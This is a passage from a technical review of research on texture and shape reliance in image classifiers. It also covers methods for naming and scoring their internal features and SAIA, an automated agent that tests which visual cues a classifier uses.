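sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of images. If the correct category comes first, second and hundredth for three images, sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50, whereas accuracy would be 0.33 and would treat the second and third images alike. Kim and colleagues calculate this separately for shape and texture, and then also report each as a share of the two together. For ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, the texture share was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images and 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS. By the new measure, the network that people most often call texture-biased has practically no bias.

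To validate the benchmark, the group checked whether the scores moved as expected across 32 versions of ResNet50 that were trained differently. Four kinds of training should encourage the use of shape, for instance by distorting textures. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant shift towards shape for all four, while the cue-conflict images showed one for two. Adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to imperceptible noise, should not affect the use of either cue. REFINED-BIAS showed no effect, but the cue-conflict images showed a large shift towards shape.

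This validation assumes that the expectations are correct. If adversarial training does make networks use shape more, the older benchmark was right about its effect. Some of the groups were also small, with only three networks each. The shape score comes from clocks and hourglasses, while the texture score comes from strawberries and coral. The share of 0.49 is good evidence that 0.77 is not a fixed property of ResNet50, but 0.49 isn't fixed either, because it would change if the ten textures were harder to recognise.

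Kim and colleagues maintain that REFINED-BIAS still measures preference, because it identifies which information a model can use when it gets that information in pure form. This is useful to know, but it differs from preference in the sense of the original test because an image with only one cue doesn't require the model to choose between cues.

### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues started from ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified with great confidence, and made four edited versions:

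- For global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces and largely spares strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written category names, without icons. The table gives accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

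| | Global shape shuffled | Local shape shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

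The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers removed much of the texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently texture-biased and rely predominantly on local shape. The two rows for ResNet50 also suggest that the architecture does not make this weakness inevitable, since better training alone raised the 28% to 62%.

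However, their numbers fit the original hypothesis better than their title suggests. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues had compared texture with *global* shape. In that comparison, seven of the study's eight convolutional networks and all four transformers lost more accuracy to the smoothing than to the 3 by 3 shuffle. People lost more to the shuffle. Many of these differences are only a point or two, and the edits may not be equally severe. But the result that contradicts "texture-biased" comes from local shape, which was not part of the comparison in the 2018 hypothesis. The line between a local contour and a texture is also partly a matter of definition, since a tabby cat's stripes, for example, have edges like a contour and repeat like a texture.

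Results from the same method also vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on medical images and found that the performance of many of the resulting networks dropped most when colour was removed. Smoothing hurt networks trained on aerial and satellite images much more than those trained on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, which may explain the difference. A label such as "ResNet50 goes by local shape" therefore needs to name the training data as well as the architecture.

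The comparison of 28% and 80% has a further problem. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each property survived the edits, using edge and gradient similarity for shape and fine local variation for texture. On a scale where the original photograph scores 1, the 6 by 6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape, while the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture. The network may have lost more accuracy under the shuffle because the shuffle removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture. The group acknowledges that its edits weaken cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

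### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put the edits on a common scale. They argue that measures of edges and fine detail can't provide one. If a photograph moves sideways by five pixels, its shape score drops sharply because its edges no longer line up with the original, even though the object is no harder to recognise.

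Their alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), estimates how much harder an edit makes it to tell the categories apart. It uses a fixed set of image measurements that do not come from any of the networks under test. They divide each image into regions at three scales, record how strongly patterns of different fineness and direction appear in each region, and combine the results into a long list of numbers. From the unedited images they then calculate a space of at most 15 dimensions in which the 16 categories lie as far apart as possible relative to their own spread. Every edited image goes into the same space. Let zᵢ be the position of image i, μₖ the mean of category k, nₖ the number of images in it, and μ the mean of all images. The separation is

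J = Σₖ nₖ‖μₖ − μ‖² / (Σₖ Σᵢ∈ₖ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖² + ε),

which compares the spread between the categories with the spread inside them. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. The index is

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_clean.

In an invented one-dimensional example, two cows lie at 0 and 2 and two camels at 8 and 10. The category means are 1 and 9, and the overall mean is 5. The spread between categories is 4 × 4² = 64 and the spread within them is 4 × 1² = 4, so their ratio, J, is 16. Suppose that blurring moves the cows to 1 and 3 and the camels to 7 and 9. The spread between categories falls to 4 × 3² = 36 and the spread within them stays at 4, so J is 9 and the SDI is 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44. An edit that bends the image and also gives 0.44 would count as equally damaging.

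Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths, and compared the two where their SDI values overlapped. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping with a similar SDI. The group concludes that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

### Did the matching cause the reversal?

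Before matching anything, Jiang and colleagues tested one representative strength of each edit. These are the percentages of accuracy that remained:

| Convolutional network | Blurred | Warped | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.1 | 72.3 | Blur |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 | Blur |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 | Blur |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 | Blur |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 | Warping |

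Four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur at these settings, and only EfficientNet needed matching to change the order. Much of the difference from the earlier study must therefore come from something other than the SDI, and the choice of edits is the obvious candidate. Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion, which moves the points of a grid in different directions and stretches the image smoothly between them. For ResNet50, the 6 by 6 shuffle had left 28% of accuracy after basic training and 62% after modern training, while grid distortion left 72%. They also replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. This probably matters less, because Burgert and colleagues had also tried blur when they compared everyday, medical and aerial images, and found similar patterns.

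There were good reasons to give up shuffling, which mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background and creates hard edges where they meet, so a drop in accuracy may have little to do with shape. But warping keeps contours continuous. A cat's ear may become longer or lean to one side and still be recognisable as an ear next to the rest of the head. If convolutional networks rely on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues argue, warping may preserve much of the information they use. The small loss would then reflect how mild the edit is, and would not count against Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

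Blur has the converse problem because it removes fine edges along with fine surface detail. At the representative setting it reduced one of the two shape measures to 0.79 and the other to 0.57. A network that depended entirely on thin contours would lose accuracy under blur, and the analysis would count the loss as reliance on texture.

Matching by SDI corrects for unequal damage only if the index measures damage fairly for both edits. Jiang and colleagues fit their space to the same 800 photographs that serve as the undamaged reference, and they keep up to 512 dimensions until the final step. With so many dimensions and so few images, part of the separation between the categories is probably accidental. Any edit would destroy that part, whether or not it removed something useful for recognition. This could bias the matching, because blur and warping may not be affected equally. Other ways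 of measuring the distance between categories gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues also caution that their conclusion depends on the edits, networks, dataset and image measurements they used.

A more direct test would compare patch shuffling with blur on the SDI scale, using the same networks. If shuffling still reduced accuracy more than equally damaging blur, the two studies would disagree because they define shape removal differently. If it reduced accuracy less, the matching would explain the disagreement, as Jiang and colleagues claim. For now, it is well supported that these networks lose more accuracy to blur than to warping, but less well supported that they rely more on texture than on shape.

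### Recognising an outline

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in the journal *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. They edited 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to a Swiss newspaper report on the study, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some became solid black silhouettes, which kept only the outline. Others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no contour. A third kind showed many small copies of an object side by side, which preserved the details inside each object but destroyed the overall outline. The design varied global shape, internal parts and texture independently, as Voss explains in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (2026).

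The networks did worse than the people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, and no network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. The networks differed widely in design and training, so the result is hard to attribute to one architecture. The pictures with many small copies usefully separate an object's parts from its surface texture. The cue-conflict images had mixed the two, as in the aeroplane full of clock faces.

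Earlier, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) had similarly concluded that such networks can encode short edge segments and how they relate, but not how they fit together into a whole. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found that most of over 1,000 models failed badly as soon as an object's contours were broken into fragments. People can usually recognize such objects by filling in the gaps.

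Networks may fail on silhouettes and fragments because nothing like them appeared in training. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues considered testing networks on images that isolate shape, such as sketches, but chose style transfer because sketches were too unlike the photographs the networks knew. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by using pairs of images made from the same local pieces, arranged differently so that each image shows a different object. A pair counts as correct only if the model recognises both objects. A model that relied only on local texture would have the same evidence for both images and could not get both right, even if it handled the unusual style well. The score measures shape ability without setting it against texture, so a model can be good at both.

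In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) draws the strongest conclusion from this line of work, arguing that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information in one direction only, are texture-biased because of their architecture and that more data or different training will not change this. The silhouette results are compatible with that view for global shape, although other architectures also fell short. For local shape, the view is hard to reconcile with the results for the two versions of ResNet50, which have the same architecture but kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy.

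### What "texture-biased" can mean

Silhouette tests measure how well a model can recognise objects from their outline alone, not whether it prefers or relies on outline when other cues are present. In Burgert and colleagues' experiments, people recognised silhouettes well but kept 97% of their accuracy when the 3 by 3 shuffle broke up the object's outline, so they could use the outline without depending on it. Similarly, a network that loses little accuracy after smoothing may still use texture in an untouched photograph. The small loss shows only that the remaining cues were nearly sufficient. To test whether one cue can compensate for the loss of another, researchers have to weaken both at once. When Burgert and colleagues did this with everyday photographs, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

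Cue-conflict images, which use style transfer to combine one category's outline with another's surface pattern, provide evidence about preference. Many convolutional networks classify these images by surface pattern more often than people do, though the measured strength of this preference depends on the images and the answer options. REFINED-BIAS measures abilities with each cue and combines them into a share, so its value of 0.49 for ResNet50 does not contradict the older 0.77. Both suppression studies measure reliance, and both found that removing colour reduces these networks' performance the least. Their results for shape and texture differ because they used those names for different things that they removed from the images.

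The label "texture-biased" would be a poor guide to how a classifier will handle blurred camera footage. The accuracy it loses to blur is a better guide, however it classifies an image of a cat with elephant skin. The label also leaves the mechanism open. Jiang and colleagues point to earlier findings that a network's intermediate layers can still contain information about shape when texture decides the answer. Researchers would have to intervene inside the network to tell whether it never detects the cat's outline or detects it but gives it little weight.

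## Putting names to a network's internal features

To find out whether a network detects a cat's outline, researchers first have to find an internal feature that responds to outlines, but these features are unlabelled. Researchers usually name a feature by running many photographs through the network, collecting those on which the feature is most active, checking where in each photograph it responds, and describing what those places have in common. A person or a language model can write the description. If the places are all wheels, researchers call it "the wheel feature", and a strategy label such as "it recognises cars by their wheels" then refers to something inside the network.

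### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this procedure into a measurement. They merged several image collections into Broden, a dataset with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

For every unit k in a convolutional layer, the group set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged the unit's activity map to the size of the image and kept the region Mₖ where the activity was above the threshold. They then compared this region with the region L꜀ that carries the label for concept c:

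IoU = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L꜀| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L꜀|.

The sums run over the images. The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the dogs cover 3,000, and the overlap is 800. The score for "dog" is then 800/3,200 = 0.25. The unit gets the name of its best-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

That is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their pixels. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project website, with names such as "dog" and "train", include scores from 0.09 to 0.29.

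To check the names, the group showed people 15 image patches for each unit and asked whether the name described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Part of the gap arises because the method can only choose names that Broden contains. The method named one unit "crosswalk", while a person named it "horizontal lines". Both names may fit the images that activate the unit most strongly, but only "horizontal lines" would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to a photograph of window blinds.

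Bau and colleagues also asked whether single units are the right things to name. They mixed all the units of a layer together with a random rotation, which loses no information because a later step can undo it. The number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Single units therefore match nameable concepts far more often than random combinations do, although many still respond to more than one thing.

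### Strong and weak activity

In an invented example, a unit processes 1,000 photographs. Its activity is 10 on ten photographs of snow, 4 on 90 photographs of dogs and 0 on the other 900, and no photograph shows both snow and a dog. Someone who looks only at the ten photographs that activate it most will call it a snow unit. But dogs account for 360 of its total activity of 460, or 78%. The unit's activity also correlates more strongly with the presence of dogs (0.75) than with the presence of snow (0.64), so "dog" is the better single name.

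Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that unit 136 in a late layer of ResNet50 responds to snow and skiing when it is very active and to dogs when it is less active. To estimate how much the weaker activity matters, they switched off each unit in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a unit most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%. A photograph that activates a unit strongly matters more than an average one, but a name based on only 15 of them leaves out nearly all of the unit's effect.

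*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports the same problem with its own names. The method uses CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image and a text match. It compares a unit's activity across many photographs with CLIP's scores for each candidate phrase on the same photographs, then picks the phrase whose scores are most similar to the activity. The names tended to fit quite well for the 0.1% of photographs that activated a unit most, but the top 1% and 5% began to show things only slightly related to the name. Colour names fit these larger sets better than other names did.

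The weaker activity may still follow a pattern. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each unit's activity into ranges and names each range separately. In many networks, low activity corresponded to general things such as sky or buildings, and high activity to more specific objects. The low activity often appeared around the object that caused the high activity. But the paper also cites an earlier finding that 31% of units respond to unrelated concepts even at their most active.

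Oikarinen and Weng address this by describing a unit with a weighted sum of concepts. For the invented unit, "10 × snow + 4 × dog" predicts the activity exactly. Their sum for unit 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Such a description is more complete than a single word but harder to turn into a short strategy label.

### Sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has units by assigning patterns to combinations of units. Suppose a layer has two units. A wheel gives them the activities (1, 0), a dog gives (0, 1) and snow gives (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to two unrelated things, but the two activities together are usually enough to identify the pattern. They can be ambiguous when patterns appear together, because a faint wheel and a faint dog, each at 0.7, produce the same activities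 as snow.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate patterns. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a network that classifies aircraft. At each position in the image, the aircraft network has a list x of 768 activities. The encoder converts it into a list z of 8,192 feature activities, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

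z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to reduce

mean squared error(x̂, x) + λ · mean|z|.

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises activity in z, so that few features are active at once. In the two-unit example, the autoencoder could describe (0.7, 0.7) as snow at strength 1, or as a wheel and a dog at 0.7 each. The total activity is 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty favours snow, which is wrong if the photograph shows a wheel and a dog. The Top-k autoencoder, a popular variant, has no such penalty. It keeps the k most active features for each input and sets the others to zero (*Beyond the Hard Budget*, 2026).

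The resulting features are often easier to name. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the images that most strongly activated the original units were mixed, while those for some autoencoder features shared a single attribute, such as blond hair, a water background or printed text. Sharma's hand-written names are less tidy. One feature responds mainly to the fairings under a wing, and more weakly to various parts of the fuselage. Another responds to rear landing gear, and sometimes to engines, but only on the Boeing 737. The name "landing-gear feature" would leave out the engines and wrongly include every other aircraft.

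The training objective does not refer to human concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the autoencoders rebuilt the original activities accurately, but their features scored poorly on most measures of understandability. Accurate rebuilding shows that the features preserve the information, but a person may still be unable to say what any of them stands for.

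### How well people understand the features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood autoencoder features from six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on photographs with category labels. The other four were general-purpose models of about ViT-B's size. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions.

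For each model, the group took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that contributed most to its classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image that activates it strongly, nine photographs in which it is highly active, and heat maps showing where it is active. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

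In the click task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to fire. Let p be the share of pixels whose heat-map value is below that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the share below the map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If 80% of the pixels have below-average activity, a click on a pixel more active than 95% of all pixels scores 0.875, and a click on one more active than 40% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.35 in this example, and less if the activity were more concentrated. This puts features with concentrated activity at a slight disadvantage, yet the models with the most concentrated features generally scored highest.

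In the description task, which used other trials, participants described a feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One score uses CLIP to measure how well the description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature fires most strongly. Mismatched pairs score about 0.19. The other measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

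| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Description matches images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

People were most confident in their names for DINOv2's features, slightly more so than for ViT-B's. But these features came last on clicks and on agreement about the names, and second to last on the match with the images.

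DINOv2's rank is less certain than the gap between confidence and performance. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different heat-map method, DINOv2 rose above SigLIP. When they scored descriptions with six alternatives to CLIP, DINOv2 came third with one of them. ViT-B stayed first on clicks, and the two models trained with category labels stayed ahead on descriptions with every alternative. The description scores compare each name with the same strong examples that participants had seen, so a good score doesn't show that the name still fits when the feature is less active.

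The group also concludes that a model's performance is independent of how understandable its features are. Six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between performance at outlining objects and the description match was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant. The best predictor of all three scores was how much a model's features concentrate their activity in small areas, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.99.

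DINOv2 does better on a different test. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a link that expresses image patches in terms of a language model's features, which already have names, so visual features don't have to be named from scratch. With this method, DINOv2 clearly outperformed CLIP at placing named features in the right part of an image, which the paper attributes to DINOv2's precise spatial information. Evidently, a model can represent location well even when people struggle to name some of its own features.

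Colin and colleagues designed new tasks because they distrusted the older two-choice test. In that test, participants see photographs that strongly activate a feature and others that barely activate it, then pick which of two new photographs activates it more. As a control, the group replaced the strong examples with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could apparently work by elimination. If the barely activating photographs show corn, for example, a new photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice.

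Accounting for control results also affects comparisons between models. An earlier study reported 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for the transformer, but ResNet50 is 23 points above its control result and the transformer is about 26 points above its own, which reverses their order.

### Names written by machines

Thousands of features are too many for people to name by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (*LLEXICORP*, 2025) gave GPT-4o the images that best represent each unit of a convolutional network and asked it what pattern they shared. It produced the name "circular holes or openings" from images of cassette reels and birdhouse entrances.

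GPT-4o then had to explain the network's answers using these names. The "circular holes" unit had helped the network recognize a lizard and was active at the animal's eye. GPT-4o therefore explained that the eye is round and has a distinct edge. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, a unit named for "wooden cylindrical objects" was active on the French fries. GPT-4o noted that fries are long and parallel too, and that they often come with cheeseburgers.

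The instructions allow this because they require the model to accept a connection if the name and the region share visual cues or if the two things often occur together. Few mismatches would fail both conditions. The unit's activity on French fries is better evidence that the name was too narrow and that the unit responds to long parallel shapes of any material. The procedure instead keeps the name and adds a plausible explanation of how it relates to the fries.

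### Scoring the names

Simulation is a stricter way to check a name. A second model, the simulator, receives the name and predicts how active the feature will be on new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a version of this test from work on language models. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and used one model to caption every cell. For each feature, they gave a language model the captions and the feature's activity in each cell for five images that strongly activated it, and the model generated a name. They then gave it captions for five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and it used the name to predict the feature's activity in each cell. Across 27 combinations of dataset, vision model and autoencoder, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. A low score doesn't mean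 that a feature is meaningless, since a caption may omit the detail the feature responds to.

The group compared the method with people's predictions and found a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The comparison used 14 images and two features, "branches" and "water". The simulation scores didn't correlate with the monosemanticity score, a popular alternative that measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a feature are to one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), these images look more alike as the monosemanticity score rises, but the score doesn't measure weaker activity or whether a particular name is right.

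*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 ways of scoring names. It starts with a unit that is active on images of three pets (two dogs and a cat) but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Name | Active images that fit the name | Fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
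| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Researchers measure the first column when they show people a unit's strongest images and ask whether the name fits. "Animal" gets a perfect score there, although it is too broad. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect scores in the second column, although they are too narrow. Only the overlap score ranks "pet" above the other names.

The group turned this into two checks, both starting from a correct set of labels. The first removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A usable score should fall in both checks, but only five of the 18 scores reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and IoU.

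Correlation passed when the images were a random sample of the whole dataset. It failed the second check when half the images were random and half were those that activated a unit most strongly, because the strongly activating images were then heavily over-represented and mistakes on ordinary images counted for too little. Chiaburu and colleagues used this kind of sample, so their scores probably penalise over-general names too lightly. They note that many of their machine-written names were rather generic.

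A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the name. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied features of language models using data from a common test, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the feature's name. Passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that counted marks and ignored the name was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, when given the number of marks in the non-activating passages. Language models that read the names were right 83.8% of the time. On new features, a rule without that information about the marks was still right 90.2% of the time.

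Chen doesn't show that the published rankings of features are wrong, and a different test on more natural passages gave encouraging results. One scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activity when it received the right names, and 0.01 when it received other features' names. The vision version needs the same control to show whether its simulator uses the names. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions instead, and the score dropped to about zero, which shows that the simulator used the captions.

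Features with known functions offer another check. Each unit in a classifier's final layer stands for one category, so its correct name is certain. Oikarinen and colleagues included such units in a second comparison, and ordinary correlation again performed best. It is less clear how to find the correct names for features deeper in the network. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points to a lack of suitable tests on complex images.

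### When a feature fires and what it does

All these scores measure how well a name predicts a feature's activity. Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether the predictions are good enough for the network to use, by replacing a unit's real activity with the activity predicted from its name and running the rest of the network. A replacement score of 1 means that the network's error on each image stayed the same, and 0 means that the predicted activity did no better than substituting the unit's average activity. The table gives results for a late layer of ResNet50. MILAN is a network trained to describe the images that activate a unit most strongly.

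| Source of the names | Correlation with activity | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, from dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, from a vision-language model | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The best names reached a correlation of 0.38, but substituting their predictions for the unit recovered only about 7% of what the network lost when the unit was replaced by its average. A name can therefore give a fair idea of when a unit fires but still be a very poor substitute for it.

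Even a name that perfectly predicted a feature's activity would not show how that activity affects the output. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, argue that most naming methods use only the input. They point out that a highly active feature may have little influence, and that a feature with negative activity can raise the score for a category. The problem is clearest when the network is wrong. If it mistakes a wolf for a husky, a method that names features after what the photograph shows will associate the active features with wolves, although some of them helped produce the answer "husky".

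Their method learns to translate a network's activity into CLIP's internal representation, placing it close to both the image and the label the network predicted. Each feature is named after the concept nearest to its translated position. The names therefore take the network's output into account, but the translation still learns only an association. A snow feature might be active whenever the network answers "husky" yet contribute nothing to that answer. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats features as hypotheses, and Sharma followed up the aircraft names by suppressing the features and recording how the output changed.

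The wheel feature described at the beginning could fire on every wheel, faint or clear, and pass every simulation test. But "it recognises cars by their wheels" would still be the wrong label if the feature's main effect were to lower the score for "boat".

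## Automated agents that guess a cue and test the guess

To find out whether wheels raise a classifier's "car" score, a researcher can remove the wheels from a picture and run the classifier again. The slow part is choosing which of many possible cues to test and making the pictures. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave both jobs to an agent called SAIA, a language model that writes and runs small programs and uses the results to choose what to try next. SAIA submits images to a classifier and gets scores back, but it has no access to the classifier's internals, so its descriptions can show at most that the classifier relies on a cue, not how it uses that cue.

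### One cycle with a suit detector

SAIA runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which receives the name of a category and a set of tools. One tool fetches the 15 ImageNet photographs that score highest for the category. Others generate an image from a description, edit an existing image, or describe what several images have in common.

Li and colleagues' poster shows a run for the category "suit", in which the three best photographs scored 0.82, 0.79 and 0.75. The agent first tested black suits, which scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22. It then tested suits in corporate settings, which scored 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76. Despite the 0.39, the agent concluded that the detector relies on corporate settings.

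The next step, self-evaluation, checks this conclusion on new images. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten of images that should score low. Every image has to contain a suit, but only the first ten should show a corporate setting. An image generator produces the pictures and the detector scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent receives the images and scores and has to revise its conclusion. This happened here because some suits in corporate settings scored low and some in other settings scored high.

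In the second round, the agent tried suits seen at an angle of 45 degrees, which scored 0.65, 0.63 and 0.35, and then compared male and female wearers. It concluded this time that the detector relies on a man wearing the suit. For the new self-evaluation, the poster shows three examples predicted to score high, which got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and three predicted to score low, which got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17. The agent accepted the conclusion and stopped.

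Revision can also narrow a description. For a teddy-bear detector, SAIA first settled on educational settings as the cue, but one image that should have scored high got only 0.41. The best scores came from images of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA pursued that cue instead. It may go through ten rounds, which costs about $3, but it usually stops after two to four.

The final check compares two groups of different pictures, so it is weaker evidence than editing a single picture. Generated men and women in suits may also differ in hair, ties and the cut of the suit, and the detector might respond to any of these. SAIA's editing tool allows a closer comparison, but the agent decides when to use it.

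### A detector with a gate behind it

To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 130 models with planted cues, including a suit detector that prefers male wearers. The planted watermarks in tests of heat maps were cues that a network had to learn during training. Li and colleagues assembled their models from existing networks instead, without training them on the cue. An object detector, Grounding DINO, gives the image a score d for the object. A second network then decides whether the cue is present. For most cues this is SigLIP, which compares the image with a phrase such as "a red bus". For the age and gender of people it is FairFace, a network that classifies faces. The final score is

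- d if the object and the cue are both present
- (1 − α)d if the object is present without the cue
- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is absent.

The number α sets how strongly the model relies on the cue. If a bird on a beach scores 0.8, an equally clear bird elsewhere scores 0.4 when α is 0.5 and 0.08 when α is 0.9. At 0.08, the second bird scores no higher than some pictures without a bird.

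There are 18 kinds of cue: five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups, and the state of the object, such as an open umbrella. Some models reverse a common association, such as a suit detector that prefers women or an apron detector that prefers men, so an agent that only guesses from stereotypes will get these wrong.

Li and colleagues grade the descriptions in two ways. To compute the predictiveness score, they repeat the self-evaluation procedure, with ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of images for which the prediction is right. If eight of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, it is 15/20 = 0.75. For the second grade, GPT-4 reads the correct description and two candidates, and picks the candidate closer in meaning to the correct description.

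The predictiveness score is almost the same as the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop, so the score favours any method that keeps trying until the test goes well. GPT-4's choices don't have this problem.

### With and without self-reflection

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The simplest describes what the highest-scoring images have in common and runs no experiments. The second, modelled on an earlier agent called MAIA, uses SAIA's tools and language model but stops at its first conclusion, so it is in effect SAIA without self-reflection. The third runs ten of these agents independently and keeps the description with the best predictiveness score.

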